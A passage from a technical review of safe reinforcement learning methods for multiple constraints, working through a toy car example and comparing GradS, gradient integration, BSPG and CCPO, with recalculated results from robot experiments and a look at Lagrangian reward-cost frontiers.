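|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary crossing | (−0.07, −0.80) | −0.53 | −0.07 | −0.60 |
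| Too fast | (0.33, 0) | +0.27 | +0.33 | −0.20 |
| Too slow | (1.80, −1.07) | +0.80 | +1.80 | −1.93 |
| Average | (0.69, −0.62) | +0.18 | +0.69 | −0.91 |

On average, the update pushes the car further past both violated limits and improves only slow driving. Even the update that penalises speeding makes the car faster, because a multiplier of 2 with a weight of 1/3 is too small to outweigh the reward. Part of the problem comes from using one constraint at a time. The random-constraint baseline's average step, (0.20, −0.93), also increases speeding, though it reduces boundary crossing.

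The multipliers eventually compensate for the low weights. If the costs stayed constant and the multiplier step size were 0.02, as before, the average GradS step would start to reduce speeding after 11 updates. For the policy to settle, each multiplier has to reach its usual optimal value divided by the constraint's average weight, which is nine times that value for speeding. The low weights therefore delay the response to a violation, but they don't by themselves change the policy that training should settle on.

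GradS also compares gradients without checking whether the costs are over their limits. When slow driving comes first in the shuffle, GradS removes speeding from the update, even though slow driving is within its limit. The published algorithm would do the same even if the multiplier on slow driving had fallen to zero, and it could then draw slow driving and apply no penalty. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the related criticism of gradient-based methods in general that two policies can have similar gradients but very different amounts of room under the limit.

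Noise can also distort the cosines, because the algorithm has only estimates of the gradients. If two estimates each contain independent noise as large as the true gradient, a true cosine of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.4, and GradS would no longer recognise the pair as redundant. Estimates from the same episodes share some of their noise, so the cosine could shrink less in practice, or even grow. Comparing the gradients also adds computation, which Yao and colleagues name as the method's main limitation. Three constraints need up to 3 cosines per update, and ten need up to 45.

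### The convergence bound

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the gradient that GradS returns, which I write here as $\hat{g}_t$ for update $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat{g}_t\|^2\right] \le \frac{J_C(\theta_0) - J_C^*}{T\alpha} + G^2\left(\mathbb{E}[N_R] + \mathbb{E}[N_C]\right) + \frac{\alpha G^2 L}{2}$$

$T$ is the number of updates, $\alpha$ the learning rate, and $J_C(\theta_0) - J_C^*$ the gap between the initial cost and the lowest possible one. $N_R$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of redundant and conflicting constraints that GradS drops per update. The proof assumes that no cost gradient is longer than $G$ and that $L$ limits how quickly the gradients change. Longer training shrinks the first term and a lower learning rate shrinks the third, but neither affects the second.

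The second term is a problem because the assumption about $G$ already limits the left-hand side. GradS returns one cost gradient, scaled by at most 1, so its squared length never exceeds $G^2$ (leaving out the multipliers, which don't appear in the bound). If GradS drops an average of at least one constraint per update, the second term alone is at least $G^2$, and the theorem adds nothing to its own assumption. For the car, GradS drops one constraint in four of the orders and two constraints in the other two, an average of 4/3, so the second term is $4G^2/3$. The assumption and the weights of 2/3 and 1/3 already limit the average to $G^2/3$, which is four times tighter and holds before any training.

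The bound can be informative only when GradS drops less than one constraint per update on average. Even then, a small cost gradient means that small changes to the policy barely affect the cost, which could still be far above its limit. The cost gradients also should not vanish at a good policy, where the gradients of the binding constraints balance the reward gradient.

Yao and colleagues interpret the last two terms as noise that helps the policy escape local optima. An upper bound can't establish this because it only limits how large the gradient can be. The support for GradS therefore comes from its experiments, in which it generally earned more reward than the vanilla sum.

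### Gradient integration

*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) presents SDAC, an algorithm that normally picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among nearby policies that meet every limit. If no nearby policy does, SDAC ignores the reward and takes a recovery step meant to reduce all the violated costs together. The car needs a recovery step because no small change to its policy can remove an excess of 15.

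The recovery step starts from a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

$$\min_g \; \tfrac{1}{2} g^\top H g \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k^\top g + c_k \le 0 \text{ for every } k$$

Here $g$ is the step and $g_k$ is the gradient of cost $k$. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly each parameter change affects the action probabilities, so the program finds the step that changes the policy least while lowering each cost by at least $c_k$. That required reduction is:

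$$c_k = \min\left(\sqrt{2\epsilon \, g_k^\top H^{-1} g_k}, \; J_{C_k} - d_k + \zeta\right)$$

The first quantity is the largest reduction that any step within the trust region of size $\epsilon$ could achieve. The second is the excess over the limit plus a safety margin, the slack $\zeta$. Taking the smaller of the two, called truncation, keeps the program from requiring a larger reduction in any single cost than one step could achieve. Kim and colleagues use it so that constraints with larger gradients don't dominate. For a cost well under its limit, $c_k$ is negative, and the program allows that cost to rise.

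With $H$ equal to the identity matrix, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and no slack, the largest possible reduction for each of the car's costs is 1. The program therefore asks for reductions of 1 in boundary crossing and speeding, and lets slow driving rise by up to 5:

$$0.8x + 0.6y \le -1, \qquad x \le -1, \qquad -0.6x + 0.8y \le 5$$

The shortest solution is (−1, −1/3). With a length of about 1.05, it falls slightly outside the trust region, so clipping shortens it to about (−0.95, −0.32). Both violated costs fall by 0.95, and the slow-driving cost rises by 0.32, well within the room available.

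The next table compares this step with the constraint parts of the other methods. It leaves out the reward gradient and rescales every direction to length 1.

| Constraint direction | Boundary crossing (5 over) | Too fast (15 over) | Too slow (5 under) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla sum | −0.98 | −0.65 | −0.22 |
| Gradient surgery | −0.96 | −0.61 | −0.27 |
| GradS, average | −0.89 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
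| Gradient integration | −0.95 | −0.95 | +0.32 |

Only gradient integration uses the current costs to set the step's direction, and it reduces speeding the most. The other three methods devote part of the step to slow driving, which needs no correction.

Its advantage over reducing one cost at a time depends on the angle between the violated costs. Suppose two costs are far above their limits and have gradients of length 1. Alternating between them lowers each by an average of $(1 + \cos\varphi)/2$ per update, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. Gradient integration lowers each by the square root of that amount:

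| Cosine of the two gradients | One cost at a time | Gradient integration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| −0.6 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Integration yields a gain of only about 5% for redundant constraints, such as boundary crossing and speeding, but it can be more than twice as fast when constraints conflict.

### Slack and convexity

The slack has a large effect on the step. Kim and colleagues recommend making it as large as possible and set it to the smallest cost limit, which would be 25 for the car. The required reduction for slow driving then becomes 1, the smaller of 1 and 20 − 25 + 25 = 20, so the step is also chosen to reduce slow driving. The solution is (−1, −2), which clipping shortens to (−0.45, −0.89). This is the same direction as the vanilla Lagrangian step, and it reduces speeding by less than half as much as the step without slack.

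Kim and colleagues prove that, with a small enough trust region, gradient integration meets all the limits after a finite number of updates. They assume that each cost is a convex function of the policy's parameters, that the cost gradients change smoothly, and that every parameter change has at least some minimum effect on the policy. They also assume that some policy keeps every cost below its limit by more than the slack. This last assumption fails with their recommended slack, because the policy would need a negative cost, which their setup does not allow.

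If the costs are convex, the quadratic program always has a solution, because moving in a straight line from the current parameters towards any feasible ones initially lowers every violated cost. With neural-network policies, a solution is not guaranteed. For example, if an erratic car broke both its speed limits and the gradients of the two constraints were exactly opposed, the program would require $x \le -1$ and $-x \le -1$ at once, which is impossible. Kim and colleagues defend the convexity assumption as common in multi-task learning, but it rules out the most severe kind of conflict.

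They also tried to show that integration needs fewer updates than reducing one cost at a time. Their argument assumes that the estimated advantages of actions are normally distributed. They acknowledge that this assumption is false and that the result is therefore only an intuition.

*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) aims to keep the policy within all its cost limits at every iteration of training, which is a stricter goal than recovery.

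### Three constraints on legged robots

Kim and colleagues tested SDAC in simulation on two four-legged robots, Mini-Cheetah and Laikago, and a two-legged one, Cassie. Each robot had to follow speed and turning commands under three constraints. It could tilt by more than 15 degrees on at most 2.5% of time steps, and its body could sink too low on at most 2.5%. The third constraint, which is not essential to safety, required its feet to follow a set stepping rhythm with an average mismatch of at most 40%. A robot that never lifted its feet would have a mismatch of 50%.

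SDAC earned the most reward and had the fewest total violations on all three robots, with five runs per method. On average, it needed 1.93 times fewer steps to satisfy all the constraints than the second-best algorithm. The comparison included CPO and OffTRC, two trust-region methods that reduced constraint violations one at a time, and WCSAC, a Lagrangian method that exceeded the limits.

The 1.93-fold figure applies to the whole algorithm, not just gradient integration. SDAC also differs from OffTRC, its closest relative, in how its critics represent future costs and how it estimates the effect of an update. A separate experiment isolates gradient integration by replacing it with a rule that reduces the first violated constraint, then the second, then the third. Integration reached the feasible region faster and trained more stably, but Kim and colleagues do not quantify the difference.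 The fixed order is also only one way to handle constraints one at a time, and choosing the worst violation might have worked better.

Gradient integration adds some computation, which grows with the square of the number of constraints. On Mini-Cheetah, training took 8.36 hours for SDAC, 6.54 for OffTRC and 16.41 for WCSAC. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues compared gradient integration with GradS. Yao and colleagues consider gradient integration hard to use outside TRPO-based methods.

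### Conflict between reward and cost

A policy can often lower two conflicting costs enough to meet both limits. But no update rule can remove the conflict between reward and cost at a constrained optimum, where any small gain in reward raises at least one binding cost.

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes BSPG, which treats the limit as a target. It starts from a theorem about problems with finitely many states and actions and one cost. If every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit, then every best feasible policy has a cost exactly at the limit. BSPG removes the part of the reward gradient that lies along the cost gradient. If boundary crossing were the car's only cost, this would leave (0.36, −0.48), which raises the reward without changing the cost to first order. BSPG then adds a correction proportional to the distance from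 the limit. With a coefficient of 0.1, the correction is (−0.4, −0.3) when the car is 5 over the limit, which lowers the cost, and (0.4, 0.3) when it is 5 under, which by design raises the cost toward the limit.

Lim and Yoo weight the reward and cost gradients according to the current average cost. As that cost approaches its limit, the weight on the cost gradient rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1, and the weight on the reward gradient falls by the same amount. When the two directions conflict, their method changes only the cost direction, removing the part that opposes the reward gradient. For the car, (−0.8, −0.6) becomes (0, −0.6). Combining this with the reward gradient still increases boundary crossing unless the weight on the cost exceeds about 0.69. Lim and Yoo accept such increases while the policy is well within its limit and rely on the weights to prevent them near the limit.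 On tasks with one cost, they report returns 10.3% to 50.2% higher than those of the best competing method that respected the limit.

### A cone of safe directions

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* presents CCPO, which first merges all the constraints into one risk score, so that the only remaining conflict is between reward and risk. To resolve it, CCPO trims both the reward and risk directions.

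At each state, CCPO measures how far each of the $m$ constraints is violated, $v_i \ge 0$, and combines the results:

$$H = \frac{1}{\vartheta} \log\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{\vartheta v_i}\right) - \frac{1}{\vartheta} \log(m + 1)$$

A large $\vartheta$ makes $H$ follow the worst violation, while a small one makes it closer to an average. $\vartheta$ also determines how much redundant constraints add to $H$. Suppose one of three constraints has a violation of 1, and then a second, redundant one also reaches 1. $H$ rises by 74% (from 0.36 to 0.62) with $\vartheta = 1$, but by only 8% (from 0.86 to 0.93) with $\vartheta = 10$.

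CCPO converts $H$ to a number between 0 and 1 and trains a critic to predict future risk. In the simplest version, where a state is either safe or unsafe, the risk is $\gamma^n$ if the first violation comes after $n$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation 10 steps away gives a risk of 0.90, and one 100 steps away gives 0.37. Unlike with a limit on total cost, a designer can't use the risk score to allow 25 steps of speeding per episode, because the score is zero only if the policy never breaks a constraint.

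If the directions for more reward and less risk conflict, CCPO removes from each the part that works against the other. Any positive combination of the two trimmed directions then raises reward and lowers risk to first order. These combinations form a cone, from which CCPO picks one where both directions contribute equally. If boundary crossing were the car's only source of risk, with a risk gradient of (0.8, 0.6) and a reward gradient of (1, 0), the trimmed directions would be (0.36, −0.48) and (0, −0.6). Their average, (0.18, −0.54), raises reward by 0.18 and lowers risk by 0.18 per unit of step size.

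The accompanying theorem guarantees that such a step strictly increases the reward and strictly reduces the risk, provided the gradients are exact and the step size is below a bound that depends on how quickly the gradients change. The angle between the directions affects only the size of the improvement, which shrinks towards zero as they become exactly opposed. When they are nearly opposed, CCPO follows the risk direction alone. A second theorem shows that the policy comes close to the lowest achievable risk after finitely many updates and stays there if, in addition, the risk gradient is large whenever the risk is far from its minimum.

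Neither theorem covers the constraints individually. The merged risk can fall while one constraint gets worse, as long as the others improve enough. The conflict between speeding and slow driving would remain in the risk score, but CCPO could not detect it.

The experiments used four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with five runs per method. The table compares CCPO with the Lagrangian method PPO-Lag and with PCRPO, Gu and colleagues' method that uses a band around the limit. Each cell gives the percentage of violations per episode, then the return.

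| Task | CCPO | PCRPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.91%, 23.72 | 42.79%, 22.03 | 46.50%, 19.25 |
| CarGoal | 0.48%, 28.61 | 11.88%, 24.87 | 48.47%, 25.75 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.30%, 25.06 | 16.82%, 8.78 | 3.29%, 21.91 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.49%, 13.86 | 6.62%, 15.24 | 17.63%, 3.28 |

CCPO had the fewest violations in the table on every task and the highest return on three. But counting violations favors methods that try to avoid them altogether, whereas PPO-Lag aims only to keep the average cost at its limit and so can exceed the limit in about half of its episodes. The results also give a single violation rate per task, so they don't show whether CCPO reduced violations of several constraints together or reduced some while increasing others.

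## What did the direct comparison of these strategies find?

Yao and colleagues compared GradS with three other strategies on the same tasks, with the same base algorithms and with two or three constraints at once. GradS balanced reward and safety best, and its lead was much clearer with three constraints than with two. The lead may come from dropping redundant and conflicting gradients, but the four strategies also differ in how heavily they penalise the agent, which could explain it instead.

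### Tasks, costs and scoring

Most of the tests used the Circle task from Bullet-Safety-Gym, a free collection of simulated environments. A robot travels clockwise around a circle and earns more reward for moving faster and staying closer to the circle's edge (Gronauer, *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, 2022). The original task has a single cost, for leaving a safety zone. Yao and colleagues used three of the collection's robots: a ball, a four-wheeled car and a drone. They also used the Goal task from Safety-Gymnasium, where a simple "point" robot or a car must reach a target among obstacles.

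They defined three yes-or-no costs:

- leaving the safety zone (in Circle) or hitting an obstacle (in Goal)
- moving faster than an upper speed limit
- moving slower than a lower speed limit

These are the same kinds of cost as in the two-parameter car example. The two-constraint tasks use the first two, which Yao and colleagues expect to be redundant because a fast robot is more likely to leave the zone or hit something. The three-constraint tasks add the lower speed limit, which they expect to conflict with the upper one. Both expectations rest on intuition. The main text reports no measured cosines, no values for the thresholds $\kappa$ and $\sigma$, and no count of how often GradS dropped a constraint. The three-constraint tasks also add both a constraint and a likely conflict, so the results can't separate the two effects.

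Yao and colleagues compared GradS with the vanilla sum, worst-constraint selection and a random-constraint baseline, which draws one constraint at random for each update and applies its multiplier in full. On Circle, they ran every strategy with PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG, using three robots and two different numbers of constraints, for a total of 24 settings. On Goal, they ran four more settings with only PPO, because earlier work had found even the single-cost versions hard for algorithms such as SAC. Each result is an average over five training runs and 20 episodes.

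They scored each strategy by its reward and by its normalised worst cost:

$$\max_i \; \frac{J_{C_i}(\pi)}{d_i}$$

A value of 1.2 means that the cost furthest above its limit, in percentage terms, exceeds it by 20%. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure for agents that learn several constraints from recorded data.

### The averages

Each cell in the next table gives the average reward, then the average normalised worst cost. The averages are over the four base algorithms in the Circle rows and over the two robots in the Goal rows.

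| Task | GradS | Vanilla sum | Worst constraint | Random constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle, two constraints | 250.1, 1.10 | 237.6, 1.03 | 250.6, 1.16 | 279.5, 2.21 |
| Car-Circle, two | 216.7, 1.11 | 141.8, 2.05 | 156.8, 1.01 | 220.9, 1.76 |
| Drone-Circle, two | 367.4, 0.92 | 230.3, 0.84 | 242.3, 0.84 | 425.4, 2.21 |
| Ball-Circle, three | 293.1, 0.77 | 164.3, 1.68 | 98.9, 1.81 | 696.3, 2.92 |
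| Car-Circle, three | 197.4, 0.72 | 22.3, 2.94 | 4.7, 2.73 | 213.0, 1.46 |
| Drone-Circle, three | 551.2, 1.01 | 311.8, 1.75 | 314.3, 1.70 | 633.5, 3.06 |
| Goal, two | 23.7, 0.98 | 0.9, 1.08 | 4.7, 1.30 | 24.8, 1.39 |
| Goal, three | 10.2, 1.01 | 2.5, 1.07 | 0.1, 1.41 | 14.4, 1.81 |

In every row, the random-constraint baseline earned the most reward but exceeded the limits, usually by a wide margin. GradS earned less, but its average worst cost was never more than 11% above the limit. With three constraints, the vanilla sum and worst-constraint selection did badly on both reward and cost.

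These averages are recalculated from the individual results because several of the averages printed in the paper don't match those results. The most important error is in the average reward for worst-constraint selection on two-constraint Ball-Circle. The paper gives 200.61, which makes the strategy look about 20% worse than GradS, but the four individual rewards (245.41, 331.41, 223.45 and 202.16) average 250.61, level with GradS. The paper also gives 503.8 instead of 696.3 for the random-constraint baseline on three-constraint Ball-Circle. For the vanilla sum on two-constraint Goal, it gives 1.72, which is the total of the two rewards, not their average.

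Some individual results look like copying errors too. With SAC on two-constraint Car-Circle, the reward is 146.39 ± 57.96 for the random-constraint baseline and 46.39 ± 57.96 for worst-constraint selection. If the second figure is missing its leading 1, the average for worst-constraint selection on that task rises from 156.8 to 181.8. On three-constraint Car-Goal, the reward is 2.22 ± 5.20 for GradS and −2.22 ± 5.20 for the vanilla sum. Either match could be a coincidence, and correcting these figures would not change the overall ranking.

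### How often each strategy met every limit

An average worst cost can be misleading because one very unsafe agent can outweigh several safe ones. On two-constraint Car-Circle, for example, the vanilla sum averages 2.05 only because its SAC agents had a worst cost of 5.57, with a standard deviation of 12.24. The other three base algorithms had worst costs of 0.61, 1.03 and 1.00. Without the SAC result on that task, the vanilla sum's average over all the two-constraint Circle settings is 0.92, lower than the 1.01 for GradS.

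The next table therefore shows how many Circle settings had a normalised worst cost of at most 1, which means the average agent met every limit.

| Strategy | Two constraints (of 12) | Three constraints (of 12) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradS | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Vanilla sum | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Worst constraint | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Random constraint | 2 | 1 | 3 |

GradS leads overall, but only because of the three-constraint tasks. With two constraints, the vanilla sum met the limits more often than GradS did. GradS broke a limit in 11 of the 24 settings, although in seven of those the excess was 6% or less. It met every limit in the other 13 settings, four with PPO and three each with TRPO, SAC and DDPG, so its successes don't depend on one base algorithm.

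With two constraints, the benefit of GradS was higher reward. GradS and the vanilla sum both met every limit in five settings, and the reward with GradS was 29% to 104% higher in all five. With DDPG on Drone-Circle, for instance, GradS had a reward of 399 and a worst cost of 0.92, while the vanilla sum had a reward of 196 and a worst cost of 0.94.

Gronauer combines the two measures as a CMDP requires: one algorithm beats another if it alone meets the limits, or if both meet them and it earns more reward. GradS beats the vanilla sum in five of the two-constraint settings and loses in two, where it exceeded a limit by only 3% and 4%. The other five have no winner because both strategies broke a limit. With three constraints, GradS wins eight settings, loses none and leaves four undecided. It also beats worst-constraint selection by 5 settings to 1 with two constraints and 8 to 1 with three,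 and the random-constraint baseline by 5 to 1 and 8 to 0.

The four Goal settings fit the same pattern on a small scale. GradS met every limit in two of them, the vanilla sum in one, and the other strategies in none.

### Why the strategies behaved as they did

Yao and colleagues attribute the vanilla sum's low reward on two-constraint tasks to overcaution caused by redundant gradients. The PPO results on Car-Circle fit this explanation well. The vanilla sum used only 61% of its tightest limit and earned a reward of 137, while GradS slightly exceeded a limit and earned 221. The DDPG results on Drone-Circle fit less well, because the vanilla sum used as much of its limit as GradS did but earned half the reward. On the two-constraint Goal tasks, the vanilla sum earned almost nothing and still broke a limit, even though a robot that stood still would probably have met both.

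Yao and colleagues argue that, with three constraints, conflicting gradients trap the vanilla agent near its starting behaviour. SAC on Ball-Circle looks like a clear case, with a reward of 0.06 and a worst cost of 3.57, whose standard deviation was only 0.06. An agent that barely moves would produce such numbers, since it would break the lower speed limit on almost every time step. But the explanation doesn't cover every failure. With TRPO on Drone-Circle, the vanilla agents had clearly learned to fly the circle, earning 536, nearly as much as the 554 for GradS, but one cost was twice its limit.

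The vanilla approach can work on these robots when there is only one constraint. Gronauer trained TRPO with one multiplier on the original Circle task, and it met the limit with the ball, the car and the drone while keeping between 75% and 96% of the reward that TRPO earned with no constraint. However, Gronauer chose the settings by a grid search for each task, so the contrast with Yao and colleagues' results could reflect tuning as well as the extra constraints.

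Yao and colleagues report that worst-constraint selection performs strongly with redundant constraints, because penalising only the worst violation avoids counting the same hazard twice. The corrected average supports this on Ball-Circle. On Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, however, the strategy earned about a third less reward than GradS at similar or slightly lower worst costs. They also say that it gets stuck when constraints conflict because it lacks random exploration, but no experiment tests this directly. One useful test would be to run GradS with all the surviving gradients added up instead of one drawn at random.

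They also credit random selection for the high rewards of the random-constraint baseline. The design of the Circle task is another possible explanation. With three constraints, the baseline spends a third of its updates penalising slow movement, which makes the robot speed up. Reward in Circle rises with speed, so these updates also tend to increase reward. Adding the third constraint, a minimum speed, raised the baseline's average reward on Ball-Circle from 279.5 to 696.3. The baseline already chose constraints at random when there were only two, so random exploration alone doesn't explain the increase. It may matter more in Goal, where the baseline also earned the most reward but the reward comes from reaching a target.

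The lower limit on speed seems to have helped GradS in the same way. With PPO on Drone-Circle, GradS met every limit in both versions of the task and earned 253 with two constraints and 416 with three. If the other limits stayed the same, the policy it learned with three constraints would also have been feasible with two, and would have earned 64% more than the policy it found with two. The reward also rose with SAC, from 413 to 591. So GradS was probably far from the best feasible policy on the two-constraint task, and the penalty for slow movement may have guided it toward policies that earn more reward.

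### From four constraints to sixteen

In a separate test, Yao and colleagues increased the number of constraints by adding new ones with similar speed thresholds and boundary positions. Each result is an average over five training runs with ten episodes each. The vanilla sum and worst-constraint selection struggled to learn safe policies, and the random-constraint baseline learned a rewarding but unsafe policy. GradS performed consistently, and the project page describes its results as almost unchanged from 4 constraints to 16 (Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, 2024). The paper lists the task as Ball-Circle, but the project page lists it as Car-Circle with PPO.

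The test shows that GradS can cope with many near-copies of a few constraints. GradS is designed for this situation, but a designer can often avoid it. Suppose one constraint allows a car at most 25 time steps above 60 km/h, and another allows at most 25 above 65 km/h. A car that meets the first also meets the second, so the designer can delete the second. Sixteen constraints, each on a different hazard and with many separate conflicts, would be a harder test.

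Near-copies also put the vanilla sum at a disadvantage that has little to do with the difficulty of the task. Suppose a task contains $K$ exact copies of one constraint, and every copy's multiplier starts at $\lambda_0$ and changes with step size $\eta_\lambda$. The gradients are identical, so only the sum of the multipliers, $\Lambda = K\lambda$, affects the policy. While the multipliers are positive, that sum follows:

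$$\Lambda \leftarrow \Lambda + K \eta_\lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right), \qquad \Lambda_0 = K \lambda_0$$

This is the ordinary update for a single constraint, with the initial multiplier and the learning rate both $K$ times as large. With eight copies, the agent starts with eight times the penalty, and the penalty changes eight times as fast. OmniSafe's documentation warns that large values for these settings can lead to low reward. Dividing both settings by $K$ would cancel the effect.

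For GradS, the penalty instead shrinks as the number of constraints grows. GradS never keeps two identical gradients in its candidate set, so the set stays small. If at most two different types of constraint can be in the set together, as in the car example, the weight on the chosen gradient is at most 2/4 with 4 constraints and 2/16 with 16. GradS still performed about equally well in both cases. Either its multipliers grew to make up for the lower weight, or its results don't depend much on the size of the penalty in that range.

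### The random-constraint baseline is not CRPO

Yao and colleagues call the random-constraint baseline "CRPO" in their tables. They explain in a footnote that they changed the original to a Lagrangian version to make the comparison fair. The change lets all four strategies use the same kind of multipliers with the same base algorithms, but it removes the main features of Xu and colleagues' method.

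Original CRPO has no multipliers and never uses an update to reduce a cost that is already within its limit. The random-constraint baseline combines the reward with a penalty at every update, and it may pick a constraint that the policy already meets.

The car shows why this matters. Slow driving is the only limit it meets, yet the baseline draws that constraint a third of the time. With a multiplier of 2, the step is then:

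$$(1, 0) - 2\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, -1.6)$$

To first order, this step, which CRPO would never take, raises speeding by 2.2 and boundary crossing by 0.8 per unit of step size. It worsens both violated costs to reduce one that is already within its limit.

Yao and colleagues explain the baseline's poor safety by an imbalance between types of constraint. If most of the constraints concern speed, random draws will mostly select speed constraints and may neglect the rest. With ten speed constraints and one boundary constraint, for example, the baseline penalises boundary crossing in only one update out of 11 on average. With original CRPO, once the ten speed costs are within tolerance, every cost update reduces boundary crossing until it is within tolerance too. The imbalance argument therefore doesn't apply to original CRPO, and the results neither support nor undermine that method.

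Yao and colleagues cite RCPO as a Lagrangian method but didn't run it. The closest substitute they tested is the vanilla sum, which can have the same expected step, but RCPO's merged critic and slow multipliers could affect how often an agent gets stuck. They didn't test gradient integration or the fixed-penalty methods either, so how GradS compares with those is unknown.

### Does GradS simply penalise less?

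The strategies differ in which gradients they use and in the total weight they put on the constraints. The table gives the average total weight per update when all the multipliers are equal.

| Strategy | Two redundant constraints | The car's three constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla sum | 2 | 3 |
| Worst constraint | 1 | 1 |
| Random constraint | 1 | 1 |
| GradS | 0.5 | 0.56 |

With the same multipliers, the vanilla sum penalises the agent four times as much as GradS in the first case and more than five times as much in the second. A lighter penalty leaves the agent freer to pursue reward, so part of GradS's gain over the vanilla sum may come from its smaller penalty rather than from comparing gradients.

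In Circle, a lighter penalty could even make the agent safer. A heavily penalised robot may learn to stay still, which violates the minimum-speed constraint. If the penalty is light enough for the reward to get the robot moving, it earns more reward and incurs less cost for moving too slowly. This could partly explain why GradS did better than the vanilla sum on both reward and safety in the three-constraint tasks.

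However, the multipliers should eventually grow enough to make up for a lighter penalty, as in the car example. The steady performance of GradS from 4 to 16 constraints is consistent with that. But compensation takes time, and an agent that has learned to stand still under a heavy early penalty may not recover when the penalty changes later. The multipliers also need enough time and freedom to grow, and the random-constraint baseline's results cast doubt on whether they had it. With TRPO on two-constraint Ball-Circle, the baseline's final worst cost was 4.51, with a standard deviation of just 0.11. A multiplier that keeps rising should not leave a cost steadily at four and a half times its limit. Perhaps the multiplier rose too slowly, reached a cap or had too little training time.

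The obvious control is a vanilla sum divided by the number of constraints. It would keep every gradient but bring the total weight down to 1. It is also easy to run, because it needs no new algorithm. If $\mu_i = \lambda_i / N$ is the weight that constraint $i$ receives after the division, then:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\left(0, \; \mu_i + \frac{\eta_\lambda}{N} \left( J_{C_i}(\pi) - d_i \right)\right)$$

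Dividing the sum by $N$ is therefore the same as running the vanilla method with its initial multipliers and multiplier learning rate both divided by $N$. If this control matched GradS, GradS's advantage over the vanilla sum would come from tuning. The control would also have the same average update as the random-constraint baseline for equal multipliers, so comparing the two would show the effect of random selection.

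Penalty size can't explain why GradS was so much safer than the random-constraint baseline. With two constraints, the choice of gradients can't explain it either. If the two constraints are neither redundant nor conflicting, both survive, and GradS draws one at random with a weight of 2/2 = 1, as the baseline does. If they are redundant or conflicting, only the first in the shuffled order survives. Each is equally likely to come first, so GradS still draws each half the time, but with a weight of 1/2. For the same multipliers, its average penalty therefore points in the same direction as the baseline's and is never larger.

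Yet the average worst cost over the 12 two-constraint Circle settings was 1.04 for GradS and 2.06 for the baseline. An imbalance in the number of constraints can't explain the gap, because these tasks have only one constraint of each type. Halving the weight is the same as halving the initial multiplier and its learning rate, which might reduce oscillation but would hardly be enough to cut the worst cost from 4.51 to GradS's 1.20. A different multiplier rule shouldn't be the cause either, because Yao and colleagues describe the strategies as part of the policy update, which follows a separate multiplier update. The most likely remaining explanations are different settings for the two methods or some detail of how they implemented the modified CRPO.

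With three or more constraints, GradS can also differ from the baseline in direction, because its comparison keeps some constraints more often than others. A researcher could test whether this helps by giving the random-constraint baseline the same average weight as GradS, so that only the selection of gradients differed. Neither the main text nor the project page reports this control or the divided vanilla sum. Both also omit the multipliers' initial values and learning rates, and how much tuning each strategy received. The main text refers readers to an appendix for implementation details, further results and training curves.

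## Would the ranking hold under other limits, tuning and measures of safety?

The GradS comparison gives one result for each combination of task, base algorithm and strategy, so it can't show whether the strategies' ranking would hold under tighter limits, more tuning or a stricter definition of safety. The studies that vary these things mostly use tasks with a single cost, but some of their findings must also apply to tasks with several costs.

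### The reward-cost frontier

The reward-cost frontier shows the highest reward a policy can achieve at each allowed cost. Its slope is the extra reward that one more unit of allowed cost makes possible. In the earlier example of two routes, the frontier is a straight line whose slope is the optimal multiplier, 0.2.

The slope of the frontier can change how methods rank. Suppose a cautious method always finishes 5 units below the limit. It loses a lot of reward by doing so where the frontier is steep, but almost none where the frontier is flat. On a flat frontier, it may therefore beat a less cautious method that sometimes exceeds the limit.

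In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured these frontiers on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with one cost each. In four of them, a simple "point" robot navigates among hazards, and in the other four, a simulated walking or running robot has a speed limit. They trained PPO with the multiplier fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10, using 10 random seeds per value. They averaged reward and cost over the last 5% of each run's 35 million time steps.

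The frontiers have very different shapes. On Point Circle, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it. On Point Button, the slope hardly changes. On Hopper, the frontier is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

The Hopper curve is probably not the true frontier. As the proof of a zero duality gap showed, some policy always lies halfway between any two others in reward and cost. A true frontier therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, so its slope can't rise again as the allowed cost grows. Either noise distorted the measured curve, or PPO's networks missed better policies in the middle. The measured frontiers depend partly on the algorithm. In a smaller test on Point Circle, SAC's curve showed a worse trade-off than PPO's.

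### Two limits, different winners

Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting the multiplier: a fixed value taken from the sweep for each limit, the ordinary update and the PID update. They used limits of 10 and 25 for navigation, and 25 and 400 for the speed tasks. They ran each setting with 10 seeds, so the whole study took 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs. The table shows reward, with cost in brackets, for three of the tasks.

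| Task | Limit | Fixed | Ordinary | PID | Most reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) | Fixed |
| Point Circle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) | PID |
| Hopper | 25 | 1292 (6.3) | 1683 (24.5) | 1444 (26.6) | Ordinary |
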